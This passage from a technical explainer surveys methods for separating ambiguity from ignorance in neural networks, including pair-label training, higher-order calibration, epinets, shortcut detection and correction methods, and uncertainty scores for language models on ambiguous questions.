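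Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct the variance with held-out pairs when there are two possible answers. Let $\hat p$ be the network's probability of a 1. For each held-out scan, they multiply the errors on its two labels, $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$. Because the labels are independent, this product averages exactly $(p^*-\hat p)^2$. At $\hat p = 0.5$ it is 0.25 when the doctors agree and −0.25 when they disagree, so it averages 0 in the ambiguous hospital and 0.25 in the clear-cut one. (With only one label, squaring its error gives 0.25 in both.)

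Comparing these products with the reported variances gives error bars that are valid however the scans and answers are related. Barber's impossibility theorem does not cover this case, because two conflicting labels show that a scan's true probability is neither 0 nor 1. But narrow error bars can require a lot of data. The example Johnson and colleagues plot used a million held-out pairs.

The method can also detect mistakes that all members of an ensemble share, because it compares the network with labels and not with other networks. In one simulation, the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. An ensemble and a Gaussian process were both confident where they had failed to fit the rapid variation. The variance from the pair-trained network matched its real error there.

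### Photographs, digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with labels from more than 50 people per image. That was enough to estimate $p^*$ quite accurately and compare each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. They trained all the networks first on another relabelled set, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and kept 5,000 images for the comparison. The other methods saw the same two labels per image, but as separate examples. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The figures are totals over all classes, and the two numbers in each pair of columns should be similar for a good method.

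| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all doubt counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

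The ensemble's variance was the same on both tasks, although its error nearly tripled. The pair-trained networks' estimates followed the change closely. SNGP trained on pairs was as accurate as ordinary SNGP, at 94.9%.

In the second experiment, each question asked about a digit of pi, and each answer was a random true statement about that digit, such as "That's an even number". Because many replies are possible, Johnson and colleagues divide a sentence's probability by its probability after the network has seen that same sentence given as an answer, $C = p(y)/p(y\mid y)$. Suppose a statement is true of a fraction $f$ of the digits that the network cannot tell apart, and that people who know the digit make the statement with probability $s$ whenever it is true. Then $p(y) = fs$ and $p(y\mid y) = s$, so $C = f$. In general, if the network is calibrated on pairs of answers, the share of its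 answers that the true source would never give is at most $1$ minus the average $C$.

Their network had not learned the 2,506th digit. The statement "That's an even number" had a $C$ of 0.53 there, close to the half of digits that are even. A statement that the digit's name has five letters, which is true of three, seven and eight, had a $C$ of 0.28, and one that spelled out "seven" had 0.094. The match was imperfect, since "Sure, that's six" had 0.25 although only a tenth of digits are six. Over 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false ones was usually slightly below the limit. Filtering by $C$ left no more false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. Some malformed sentences had a $C$ of 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated network, so Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting any answer whose $C$ is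 far from 1 in either direction.

In the third experiment, a network learned to copy experts who cross a frozen lake on a grid. Each round had one unsafe patch, which the experts always avoided but the network could see only half the time. Both demonstrations in a training pair came from the same round. If the first expert crossed at some point, that point was safe, so the second expert was more likely to cross there too. When the patch was hidden, the probability of any crossing therefore rose after peeking, and a rule that required $C$ to be within 0.05 of 1 rejected those routes and kept routes around the lake. When the patch was visible, the rule allowed the shortcut across the ice. Johnson and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, illustrated with sample routes.

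### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but different mixtures can share both. Suppose that in a fourth hospital, 84% of the scans are evenly ambiguous, 8% certainly need a cast and 8% certainly don't. The variance is 0.04, as in the mixed hospital, and each of the four kinds of pair is as common in one hospital as in the other. But the average ambiguity, measured by entropy, is 0.611 in the mixed hospital and 0.582 in the fourth. Three labels per scan wouldn't distinguish the two hospitals either, but four would, because all four agree on 24.8% of the scans in the mixed hospital and on 26.5% in the fourth.

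Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of labels, $k$. They call a network higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it reports for an input matches the real mixture of true probabilities among all inputs that receive the same report. They prove, without assumptions about the data, that such a network's estimate of ambiguity is correct on average over those inputs, and that its epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the mean prediction. With $k$ labels per input, the first $k$ moments of the mixture can be recovered, which are the averages of $p^*$, $p^{*2}$ and so on up to $p^{*k}$.

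How many labels a hospital needs depends on how it measures ambiguity. Two are enough for $4p(1-p)$, because it contains no power of $p$ above the square, but estimating entropy takes more. When there are two possible answers, the guaranteed error in recovering the whole mixture shrinks like $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ with $k$ labels, from 25 percentage points with 4 labels to 5 points with 100.

The procedure leaves the original network unchanged. It sorts the inputs into groups by the network's output, collects $k$ labels for each input in a sample from each group, and reports the tallies as the second-order distribution. The amount of labeling needed depends on how many different tallies are possible. With two answers there are $k+1$, but with ten answers and ten labels there are 92,378. Ahdritz and colleagues give a formula for the number of inputs per group sufficient to get within 0.1 of the true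 distribution of tallies with 95% certainty. The result is about 1,000 with two answers and two labels, and nearly 13 million with ten of each. These numbers cover the worst case, and real data may need far fewer.

On CIFAR-10H, they sorted images into 100 groups by favoured class and confidence. The estimates of ambiguity improved as $k$ grew, and clearly so beyond two labels. The images with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects that people recognised easily but that were cropped closely or seen from odd angles. Those with the largest share of ambiguity were mostly of poor quality, although one was an apparently clear picture of a cat in someone's arms that the annotators disagreed about.

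Grouping by output works poorly for the wrist network because scans A and B both get 50% and fall into the same group. Suppose nine in ten scans in the group are like A, and the rest show the implant, with a fracture in half of them. Every scan then gets a variance of 0.025, which is right for the group as a whole but too high for A and far too low for B. A network trained directly on pairs could do better by learning that doctors agree whenever the implant is present, but two implant scans would hardly be enough to learn this from. Even on CIFAR-10H, Johnson and colleagues' networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances until a penalty was added to discourage this.

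### Joint predictions from single labels

A network can also predict two labels jointly without ever training on a pair. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, describe a drawing that a network rates as 50% duck and 50% rabbit. Two tables for the answers of two random people fit this output. In one, all four combinations have a probability of 25%. In the other, both people say "duck" or both say "rabbit", with 50% each. An epistemic neural network, as they define it, can express either table by means of an extra random input $z$:

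$$p(y_1,y_2\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y_1\mid x,z)\;p(y_2\mid x,z)\big]$$

If the network gives 50% for every $z$, the result is the first table. If it gives "duck" for positive $z$ and "rabbit" for negative $z$, the result is the second. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ selects the member.

Their own design, the epinet, adds a small network to an ordinary one. Part of the small network has fixed random weights, so before training the output varies with $z$ for every input. Training on ordinary single labels adjusts the epinet's other weights to cancel this variation where there are examples, but the variation remains where there are few. On ImageNet, an ordinary network with an epinet made better joint predictions of labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, and it had fewer weights than two of those networks.

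Single labels cannot determine how much doubt remains, so that depends on the fixed random part. This may work well for scan B, because two examples would cancel little of the variation. It would fail in the clear-cut hospital, where thousands of similar-looking scans with evenly divided labels push the output to 50% for every $z$, which gives the table for ambiguity. In the CIFAR-10H comparison by Johnson and colleagues, an epinet's estimated variance was 0.015 when the actual error was 0.071, and 0.087 when the actual error was 0.163 on the harder task.

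### Separate outputs for disagreement and error

If several people have labelled each input, a network can also learn to predict their disagreement directly. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose two readouts of a hidden layer held up fairly well on ambiguous questions, do this with small networks called heads. In their main design, a fixed language encoder turns a restaurant review into features, and one head predicts intermediate concepts such as the quality of the food and the service. The network then predicts the overall rating from these concepts.

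A second head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels for each concept. If three of five people mark the service as good and two mark it as unknown, the head's target is 0.67. A third head, for epistemic uncertainty, learns to predict the size of the network's error on the concept. The two uncertainty heads have separate weights, use different directions of the features and receive no training signal from each other's targets.

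The table gives rank correlations for an ensemble and for the separate heads, on the restaurant reviews (CEBaB) and on MAQA\*, the questions with several right answers:

| Correlation | Reviews: ensemble | Reviews: heads | MAQA\*: ensemble | MAQA\*: heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two uncertainties | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguity estimate with measured ambiguity | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
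| Epistemic estimate with errors | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because training penalised correlation between the heads and so a low value is partly built in. In runs on the reviews without that penalty, the correlation between the heads was still only 0.175, but the epistemic head's correlation with errors was almost zero, at 0.018. Accuracy in those runs was also just 58.6%, against 82.3% in the main experiment, so the penalty may not be the only difference. On a set of comments labelled with 28 emotions, the ambiguity head's correlation with disagreement fell to zero.

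Two further experiments suggest that uncorrelated heads don't necessarily measure ambiguity well. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the ambiguity head's training target, the heads stayed nearly uncorrelated, but the match with annotator disagreement dropped from 0.74 to 0.25. When they removed both the penalty and the separate feature directions on MAQA\*, the correlation between the heads rose to 0.85, but the match with measured ambiguity improved from 0.45 to 0.91. They take the rise in correlation as evidence that the architecture matters. The same result suggests that forcing the heads to be uncorrelated can make one of them less accurate, perhaps because networks make more errors on ambiguous questions.

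*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, CREDENCE, which measures epistemic uncertainty by how much five concept heads disagree. On the restaurant reviews, its ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.785 with how many annotators chose "unknown", which the test used as its measure of ambiguity. Removing that output lowered the correlation to 0.356 and left the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and errors at about 0.29. But if a review never mentions noise, the annotators may all agree on "unknown" for the noise level, so the ambiguity output may partly detect whether the review mentions the topic.

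The ambiguity heads are reasonably named, because they are trained to predict disagreement between labels. The error-trained head's name fits less well. On scan A the network's 50% is correct, but any single label is 0 or 1, so the recorded error is 0.5. On scan B the error is also 0.5. A head that learned its target perfectly would give both scans the same epistemic uncertainty, and only the ambiguity head would tell them apart. Mukherjee and colleagues' argument that the two heads become uncorrelated assumes that the ambiguity has already been subtracted from the error, but their stated training loss does not subtract it. A second label would make it possible to distinguish the scans, because the product of the two signed errors averages 0 for scan A and 0.25 for scan B.

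### When a second label is missing or misleading

Events that happen only once have no second label, but some labels are easy to repeat. Ahdritz and colleagues mention crowdsourced labels and small networks that learn from a large one, which can label the same input as often as necessary. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) adds laboratory experiments that scientists routinely repeat, and extends pair prediction to numerical answers. For these, the covariance of the two predicted measurements replaces the variance above. Suppose a network cannot tell apart two equally common set-ups with true averages of 10 and 14, and each measurement has a noise variance of 9. The total variance is 13, and two independent measurements of the same set-up have a covariance of 4, which is the epistemic part.

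Copying a single label to make a pair does not work. Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance then equals the total variance, here 13, so the method counts all the noise as ignorance. Even occasional copying distorts the result. If the second doctor in the ambiguous hospital copies the first doctor's reading one time in five, the variance rises from 0 to 0.05, which is more than in the mixed hospital, where the scans really differ. Shared mistakes are harder to notice. If every doctor at a hospital overlooks the same kind of hairline crack, their labels always agree, and a network that repeats their mistake has a variance of zero.

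With a fixed labeling budget, collecting two labels per scan halves the number of scans that can be labeled. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to balance the two, and how well their method detects inputs unlike the training data.

Like ordinary calibration, these guarantees hold only for inputs from the same source as the labelled ones. At the hospital with the marker, 99 of 100 marked scans show a fracture. Suppose doctors agree on every marked scan. A pair-trained network that relies on the marker assigns a fracture a probability of 99%, and 100% after peeking, so it estimates a variance of 0.0099, which is correct at that hospital. At the clinic that prints the marker on every scan, where one patient in ten has a fracture, the estimate is still 0.0099, but the average squared error is 0.88. Collecting a hundred labels per scan at the hospital would not change the estimate, because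 the marked scans there would still nearly always show a fracture.

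## Testing whether a confident answer rests on a spurious pattern

Lin and colleagues proved that pooled scans and answers cannot show whether the marker or the bone is the feature to trust, so checking what the network's 99% confidence rests on requires outside information. Which test a hospital can run depends on whether it knows which scans carry the marker, has unlabelled scans from the clinic where the marker is unrelated to the answer, or can cover the marker and run the network again.

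### Comparing errors where marker and answer conflict

Suppose the hospital notes whether the marker appears on each of 10,000 held-out scans. As before, half the wrists have a fracture, and the marker is on 99% of the fractured wrists and 1% of the sound ones. The network relies mostly on the marker and gives almost every answer with about 99% confidence. The results are invented:

| Group | Scans | Right answers | Accuracy |
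|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, marker | 4,950 | 4,930 | 99.6% |
| Fracture, no marker | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No fracture, marker | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| No fracture, no marker | 4,950 | 4,940 | 99.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,885 | 98.9% |

The network is calibrated overall, but it gets only 15 of 100 scans right when the marker and the answer conflict. Researchers usually report the accuracy in the worst group, here 10%, or the unweighted average of the group accuracies, here 57%.

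A low score in one group can come from harder images or a rarer diagnosis as well as from a shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a chest X-ray network that was right on 90.8% of images overall but on only 22.0% in the worst group defined by diagnosis, race and sex. The network may have picked up race or sex from the images, or it may have done badly on one diagnosis for everyone. A better test compares images that have the same correct answer. Among the sound wrists in the table, for example, accuracy is 99.8% without the marker and 10% with it.

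This result describes the network as a whole, but the error rates can also be used to correct individual answers. At the clinic that prints the marker on every scan, 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. If the error rates stay the same, the network will report a fracture for nearly all of them and for 810 of the 900 others. A doctor who sees "fracture, 99%" should therefore read it as about an 11% chance of a fracture. That figure is the same for every scan reported as a fracture, so it does not distinguish scan C from an obvious break.

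The test also requires someone to have thought of the marker. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a related limit for methods that train a network to minimise the worst error among named groups. However one divides the patients, there is at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible worst error among the remaining groups, or some network that achieves it does worse on the omitted group than an ordinarily trained network would. The proof does not imply that every omitted group suffers, but relevant groups often become known late. Their example is COVID-19, where new variants and vaccines kept changing which patients doctors needed to tell apart.

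### Training networks to disagree

The clinic may have thousands of scans that nobody has labelled. An ordinary ensemble would be no help with them, because all its members learned the marker and would agree on 99%. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use such scans to force a disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first network as usual and then a second one with the loss

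$$L_{\text{train}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[A(\tilde x)\big], \qquad A(\tilde x) = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss on the hospital's labelled scans. For an unlabelled scan $\tilde x$ from the clinic, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities of a fracture. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two networks give different answers when each answer is drawn independently from its network's probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight given to disagreement.

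Suppose the first network gives a sound wrist at the clinic a 99% probability of a fracture:

| Second network's probability of a fracture | Penalty $A$ |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.92 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.02 |

The second network has to be right on the hospital's scans and disagree with the first network on this one. It can do both by using the bone. Reversing all its answers would make it wrong on the hospital's scans, and using the marker would lead it to the same answers as the first network. When it uses the bone, the two networks give 99% and 1%, which average to 50%, and the mutual information is 0.637. The ensemble therefore flags a scan on which ordinary members would have agreed.

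Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two yes-or-no features both match the label perfectly in training and the first network uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain both combinations in which the features conflict, the best second network uses only the other feature. The clinic's scans include just one of these combinations, the marker without a break, so they would not determine how the second network classifies a break without a marker.

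In one test, the colour of each digit matched the answer during training but was random at test time. Ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy, and D-BAT gave 90.2%. On images of a digit above a vehicle, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things in place of the vehicles. On microscope images of tissue from a new hospital, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one.

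These figures are for the better of the two networks, and choosing it required labelled validation images. In the artificial datasets, the spurious link no longer held in those images. Disagreement between the networks can therefore show that two rules fit the training data, but choosing between the rules requires labels or outside knowledge.

DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in the same year, also uses unlabelled data but measures diversity differently. It minimises the mutual information between the two networks' answers, so that knowing one network's answers does not help to predict the other's. Pagliardini and colleagues object that two networks that always give opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information, so minimising it discourages complete disagreement. In their toy example, the two features conflicted on every unlabelled point. Maximising disagreement selected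 the rule based on the second feature, while minimising mutual information selected a rule that mixed both features.

That example suits D-BAT. If all four combinations of marker and break were equally common among the unlabelled scans, the marker rule and the bone rule would have zero mutual information, as DivDis requires. D-BAT would penalise the second network for agreeing with the first on half of these scans, even though both would be right on that half. Which measure works better depends on the mix of unlabelled scans, which nobody knows without labels. D-BAT has a practical advantage because its penalty is a sum over single images and works with small batches, whereas DivDis has to estimate mutual information from a large part of the data.

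Unlike a worst-group test, D-BAT gives every scan its own uncertainty score. Pagliardini and colleagues tested these scores with ensembles of four models, trained on five CIFAR-10 classes with the other five as unlabelled data. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident on images from CIFAR-100, while D-BAT ensembles were mostly below 70%. The D-BAT ensembles were also 0.8 points less accurate on familiar images. But the CIFAR-100 images were of unfamiliar objects, so this result does not show how well the scores identify confident mistakes caused by a shortcut.

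The disagreement can also be an artefact of the training. If the clinic's scanner produces brighter images, the second network can follow the marker on dark images and answer "no fracture" on bright ones. It then satisfies both parts of the loss without using the bone. Pagliardini and colleagues find that large networks are more prone to this problem. The penalty can also make the second network wrong where the first is right, such as on the clinic's real fractures. The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to one millionth across their experiments, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on how it is tuned. A high score is a reason to have a specialist look at the scan, but it doesn't prove that the first network relied on the marker.

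### Editing the suspected feature

We can test directly whether a network relies on the marker by covering it and running the network again. In the earlier network that combined both sources of evidence, the marker changes the odds of a fracture by a factor of 99, and the bone changes them by a factor of about 32.

| Marked scan | Probability of fracture | With the marker covered | From the bone alone |
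|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious break | 99.97% | 25% | 97% |
| Intact bone | 75% | 0.03% | 3% |

Removing the marker lowers the probability of a fracture by 75 points on both scans, which shows how strongly each answer depended on it. The new probability shouldn't be read as a corrected confidence, because the network has learned to treat a missing marker as evidence against a fracture. This is why it gives an obvious fracture only 25%. An edit can therefore measure how much one prediction depends on a feature, but it doesn't show what the prediction should have been.

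*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such tests for text classifiers. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the first step, a language model receives 5,000 pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The program discarded faulty and duplicate proposals, leaving 172 of 625. A statistical filter then selected patterns that were associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data, and the ten best went on to the next step.

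A pattern can correlate with an answer in the data without the network using it, so the screening step tests the network on pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct answer, such as pairs with a negation that are not contradictions. The negation pattern passes if the network answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without a negation. All ten patterns passed this test.

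These pairs might still differ from the others in some further way, so the last step edits them. One language model rewrites each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the relationship has not changed. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $y$ is the answer that goes with the pattern, the shift is

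$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

The procedure counts a pattern as a shortcut if the average shift is a statistically significant drop of more than 3 points. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two language networks, BERT and the more thoroughly pretrained RoBERTa. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the answer with the pattern divided by the odds without it.

| Pattern | Answer it goes with | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Networks that use it |
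|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolutes of opposite meaning | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, a difference that no one could have found by examining the data alone. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a network may ignore even a strong correlation. However, the average shift for the pattern in that row was almost as large as the shift for negation, which passed the test. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so a shortage of examples may explain the result equally well.

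They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the statistical filter picked out words such as "excellent". Removing these words while keeping the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples counted as a shortcut. This is a useful control, but a network that relied on a list of positive words would also pass if the edit replaced one listed word with another.

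The test measures how much a network relies on a pattern, but people must judge whether that reliance is a mistake. For a network that detects toxic comments, removing religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The procedure classed both as shortcuts, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the correct answer unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava add that an edit can change other properties of the text, and that patterns often disappear together, so the shift is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. They report the average shift for each pattern, but comparing a single text with its edited version also gives the shift for that prediction.

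ShortcutProbe looks for spurious patterns without anyone having to name or edit a feature. Zheng and colleagues take held-out images with ordinary labels and record their features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. For each answer, they collect images that correctly received it and images of other classes that wrongly received it. They then search for a few directions in feature space that are enough to produce the answer for both sets. In the hospital's case, images of fractured wrists and of sound wrists misclassified as fractured might share the direction that represents the marker. Finally, they retrain the output layer to be right when it receives the full features and wrong when it receives only the shared part.

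On the chest X-rays, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 22.0% to 75.0%, while overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Retraining with randomly chosen directions also helped somewhat, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the method had found the shortcuts. Images of different classes can also share a legitimate feature, as when a healed fracture resembles a fresh one. In principle, the network's confidence based on the shared part alone could serve as a warning for a single scan, but Zheng and colleagues use the directions only for retraining.

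### What an attribution map can show

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that contributed to one prediction, so it can draw attention to a marker that nobody had suspected. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common way to make one, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for an answer and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it receives the relevance

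$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

If the marker contributes 3 to a fracture score of 4 and the bone contributes 1, their relevance values are also 3 and 1. The calculation continues back to the pixels, whose relevance adds up to the original score.

Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs that all had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The maps highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces they showed that the mouth had played no part. The maps only show where the evidence came from, but a person who knows that watermarks don't cause smiles can conclude that the network uses a shortcut.

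A map is hard to interpret when features overlap. If it highlights the bone, it doesn't show whether the network used a break or the scanner's typical contrast. It is even harder to see from a map that the network relied on a marker's absence. If contributions are pixel values times weights, an empty black corner has a value of zero and gets no relevance, even if the network outputs 1% because the corner is empty. A few reassuring maps are also weak evidence about the network as a whole, since the images may not have contained the spurious feature.

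Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) addresses this last problem by sorting the maps of many images into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different way of reaching the answer. Delzer and Bender found it reliable only when the spurious feature was simple. It sometimes separated images by a cue they had not planned, such as a black bar across some tissue samples. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they had to draw the clusters by hand. Maps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily produce good clusters.

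### Correcting a network with few conflicting examples

Delzer and Bender mainly asked which methods can remove a suspected shortcut. This problem is studied under several names, including distributionally robust optimization, shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated signals. Researchers seldom compare methods across these fields.

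The study used five image datasets. In one, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the spurious feature. The others paired smiles with watermarks, hair colour with gender, cancer in tissue samples with the colour cast of the hospital's images, and the maturity of ovarian follicles with their size. All but the follicle dataset came in two versions of 1,000 images each, making nine tests. In each 1,000-image version, each conflicting group had only eight training images and two validation images. Each follicle group had at least 93 training images.

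Four of the five methods require a group label for each image. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table gives averages over the nine tests, where the methods that require group labels were given correct ones.

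| Method | What it does | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equally large groups | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the spurious feature's direction from the features | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
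| CFKD | Adds altered images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests, but it brought no improvement on one version of the tissue images. Both Delzer and Bender have also co-written papers on CFKD, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data rather than a human expert, so CFKD received information that the other methods did not. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage. It normally uses images held back from the original training, but here the network had usually memorised all 32 images available for retraining, which left almost no error to learn from. The method did much better on the follicles, where it could use 93 images per group, raising average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

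Group labels are rarely available in practice. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine tests. In one of those five, just 6 of the 30 images it assigned to a conflicting group belonged there. Results with SpRAy's labels were usually worse.

Having only two validation images in a conflicting group also made it hard to choose among corrected networks. A network that is right on only 30% of a conflicting group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. In the study, this problem affected methods with many settings most. For hair colour, P-ClArC scored higher in validation when applied after the first layer, but worked better on the test images when applied after the sixth. When the group labels came from SpRAy, choosing an RR-ClArC network by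 its validation score worked no better than choosing one at random, even for the follicles, which had more validation images.

The study ranks methods by accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether a corrected network's 99% confidence is more trustworthy, though Delzer and Bender did plot confidence for the squares. Group DRO corrected about half of the errors in the conflicting groups of one version, but it also made the network less confident about ordinary images. RR-ClArC and CFKD corrected more errors and left smaller regions of low confidence. A hospital that corrected its network would still have to check calibration separately for sound wrists with the marker, and two such scans would not be enough.

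## Ignorance, ambiguous questions and confident error in language models

Spurious confidence, genuine ambiguity and thin experience look different in text than in an X-ray, because a chatbot can reply in any words and the user's question may be unclear.

The question "Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly around Jammu, gained official status in India in 2003?" has only one right answer, Dogri. A model with thin experience, meaning it was trained on little text about the subject, may still name a different language each time it is asked.

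The question "Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in that region, has official status in India?" is ambiguous. Even a model with perfect knowledge of Indian languages cannot answer it without learning which region the user means.

Suppose a language model is asked where Dimitar Malinkov, an invented man, was born. Its training data never mentions him, but most people in the data with similar surnames were born in Russia, so the model may answer "Russia" every time. This pattern is spurious for the grandchildren of emigrants, whose surnames predict little about where they were born.

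A clear question, such as a request to name one side in the English Civil War, can also have several right answers. This spreads out $p^*$ just as an unclear question does, but a chatbot can answer by naming either side. When a question leaves the region unclear, the chatbot should ask the user which one they mean.

### One question in three versions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether uncertainty methods can handle these differences. They started from MAQA, the collection that Tomov and colleagues turned into MAQA\*, and used GPT-5 to rewrite each question in three ways. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the last omits a detail that a person would need to answer it. All three versions share a topic, so the topic is unlikely to explain a difference in results.

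Graduate students checked every version. GPT-5 had the most trouble with the unclear questions. When it failed, it either removed so much that little more than "Who said that?" remained or left in enough detail to give an answer. The students edited 218 of its 592 unclear questions and rejected 26. After all the checks, 539 complete triplets remained.

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions correctly and 71% to 77% of those with several right answers. When a question was unclear, they almost always picked one interpretation and answered on that basis. Llama asked for clarification or declined to answer 19 times in 539, Qwen 4 times and Gemma never. The instructions probably contributed to this, since they required a short answer with no extra text.

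Goloburda and colleagues compared 20 uncertainty methods, including hybrids that combine token probabilities with agreement among sampled answers. To score each method, they discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with those it rated most doubtful, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. Discarding 30 leaves 100% accuracy if the ranking is perfect and about 70% if it is random. The rejection score is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random.

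The ranges below cover the three models. For the column on unclear questions, Goloburda and colleagues pooled the unclear questions with the single-answer ones and counted any direct answer to an unclear question as wrong.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Unclear questions added | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (token probabilities) | 0.57–0.59 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.35–0.49 |
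| Number of distinct meanings (agreement) | 0.39–0.53 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.38–0.53 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy (hybrid) | 0.53–0.61 | 0.48–0.64 | 0.39–0.53 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Semantic density (hybrid) | 0.47–0.74 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.32–0.54 |
| Stated probability of being right | 0.43–0.57 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.37–0.56 | 0.26–0.44 |

Unclear questions lowered the methods' performance most consistently. The models nearly always answered them, which counted as an error by definition, so about half of the pooled answers were wrong for this reason. A good method had to rate those answers as doubtful, but mean token entropy often didn't, because a model that settles on one interpretation can give its answer a high probability.

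Questions with several right answers weakened semantic entropy less than Goloburda and colleagues' summary suggests. Its score fell from 0.61 to 0.48 for Gemma, but hardly changed for Qwen and rose slightly for Llama. This does not contradict the near-chance scores that Tomov and colleagues reported, because they compared a model's probabilities with $p^*$, while this test checked only whether its answer was acceptable. Entropy can help predict mistakes even when it is a poor measure of how far the model's probabilities diverge from $p^*$.

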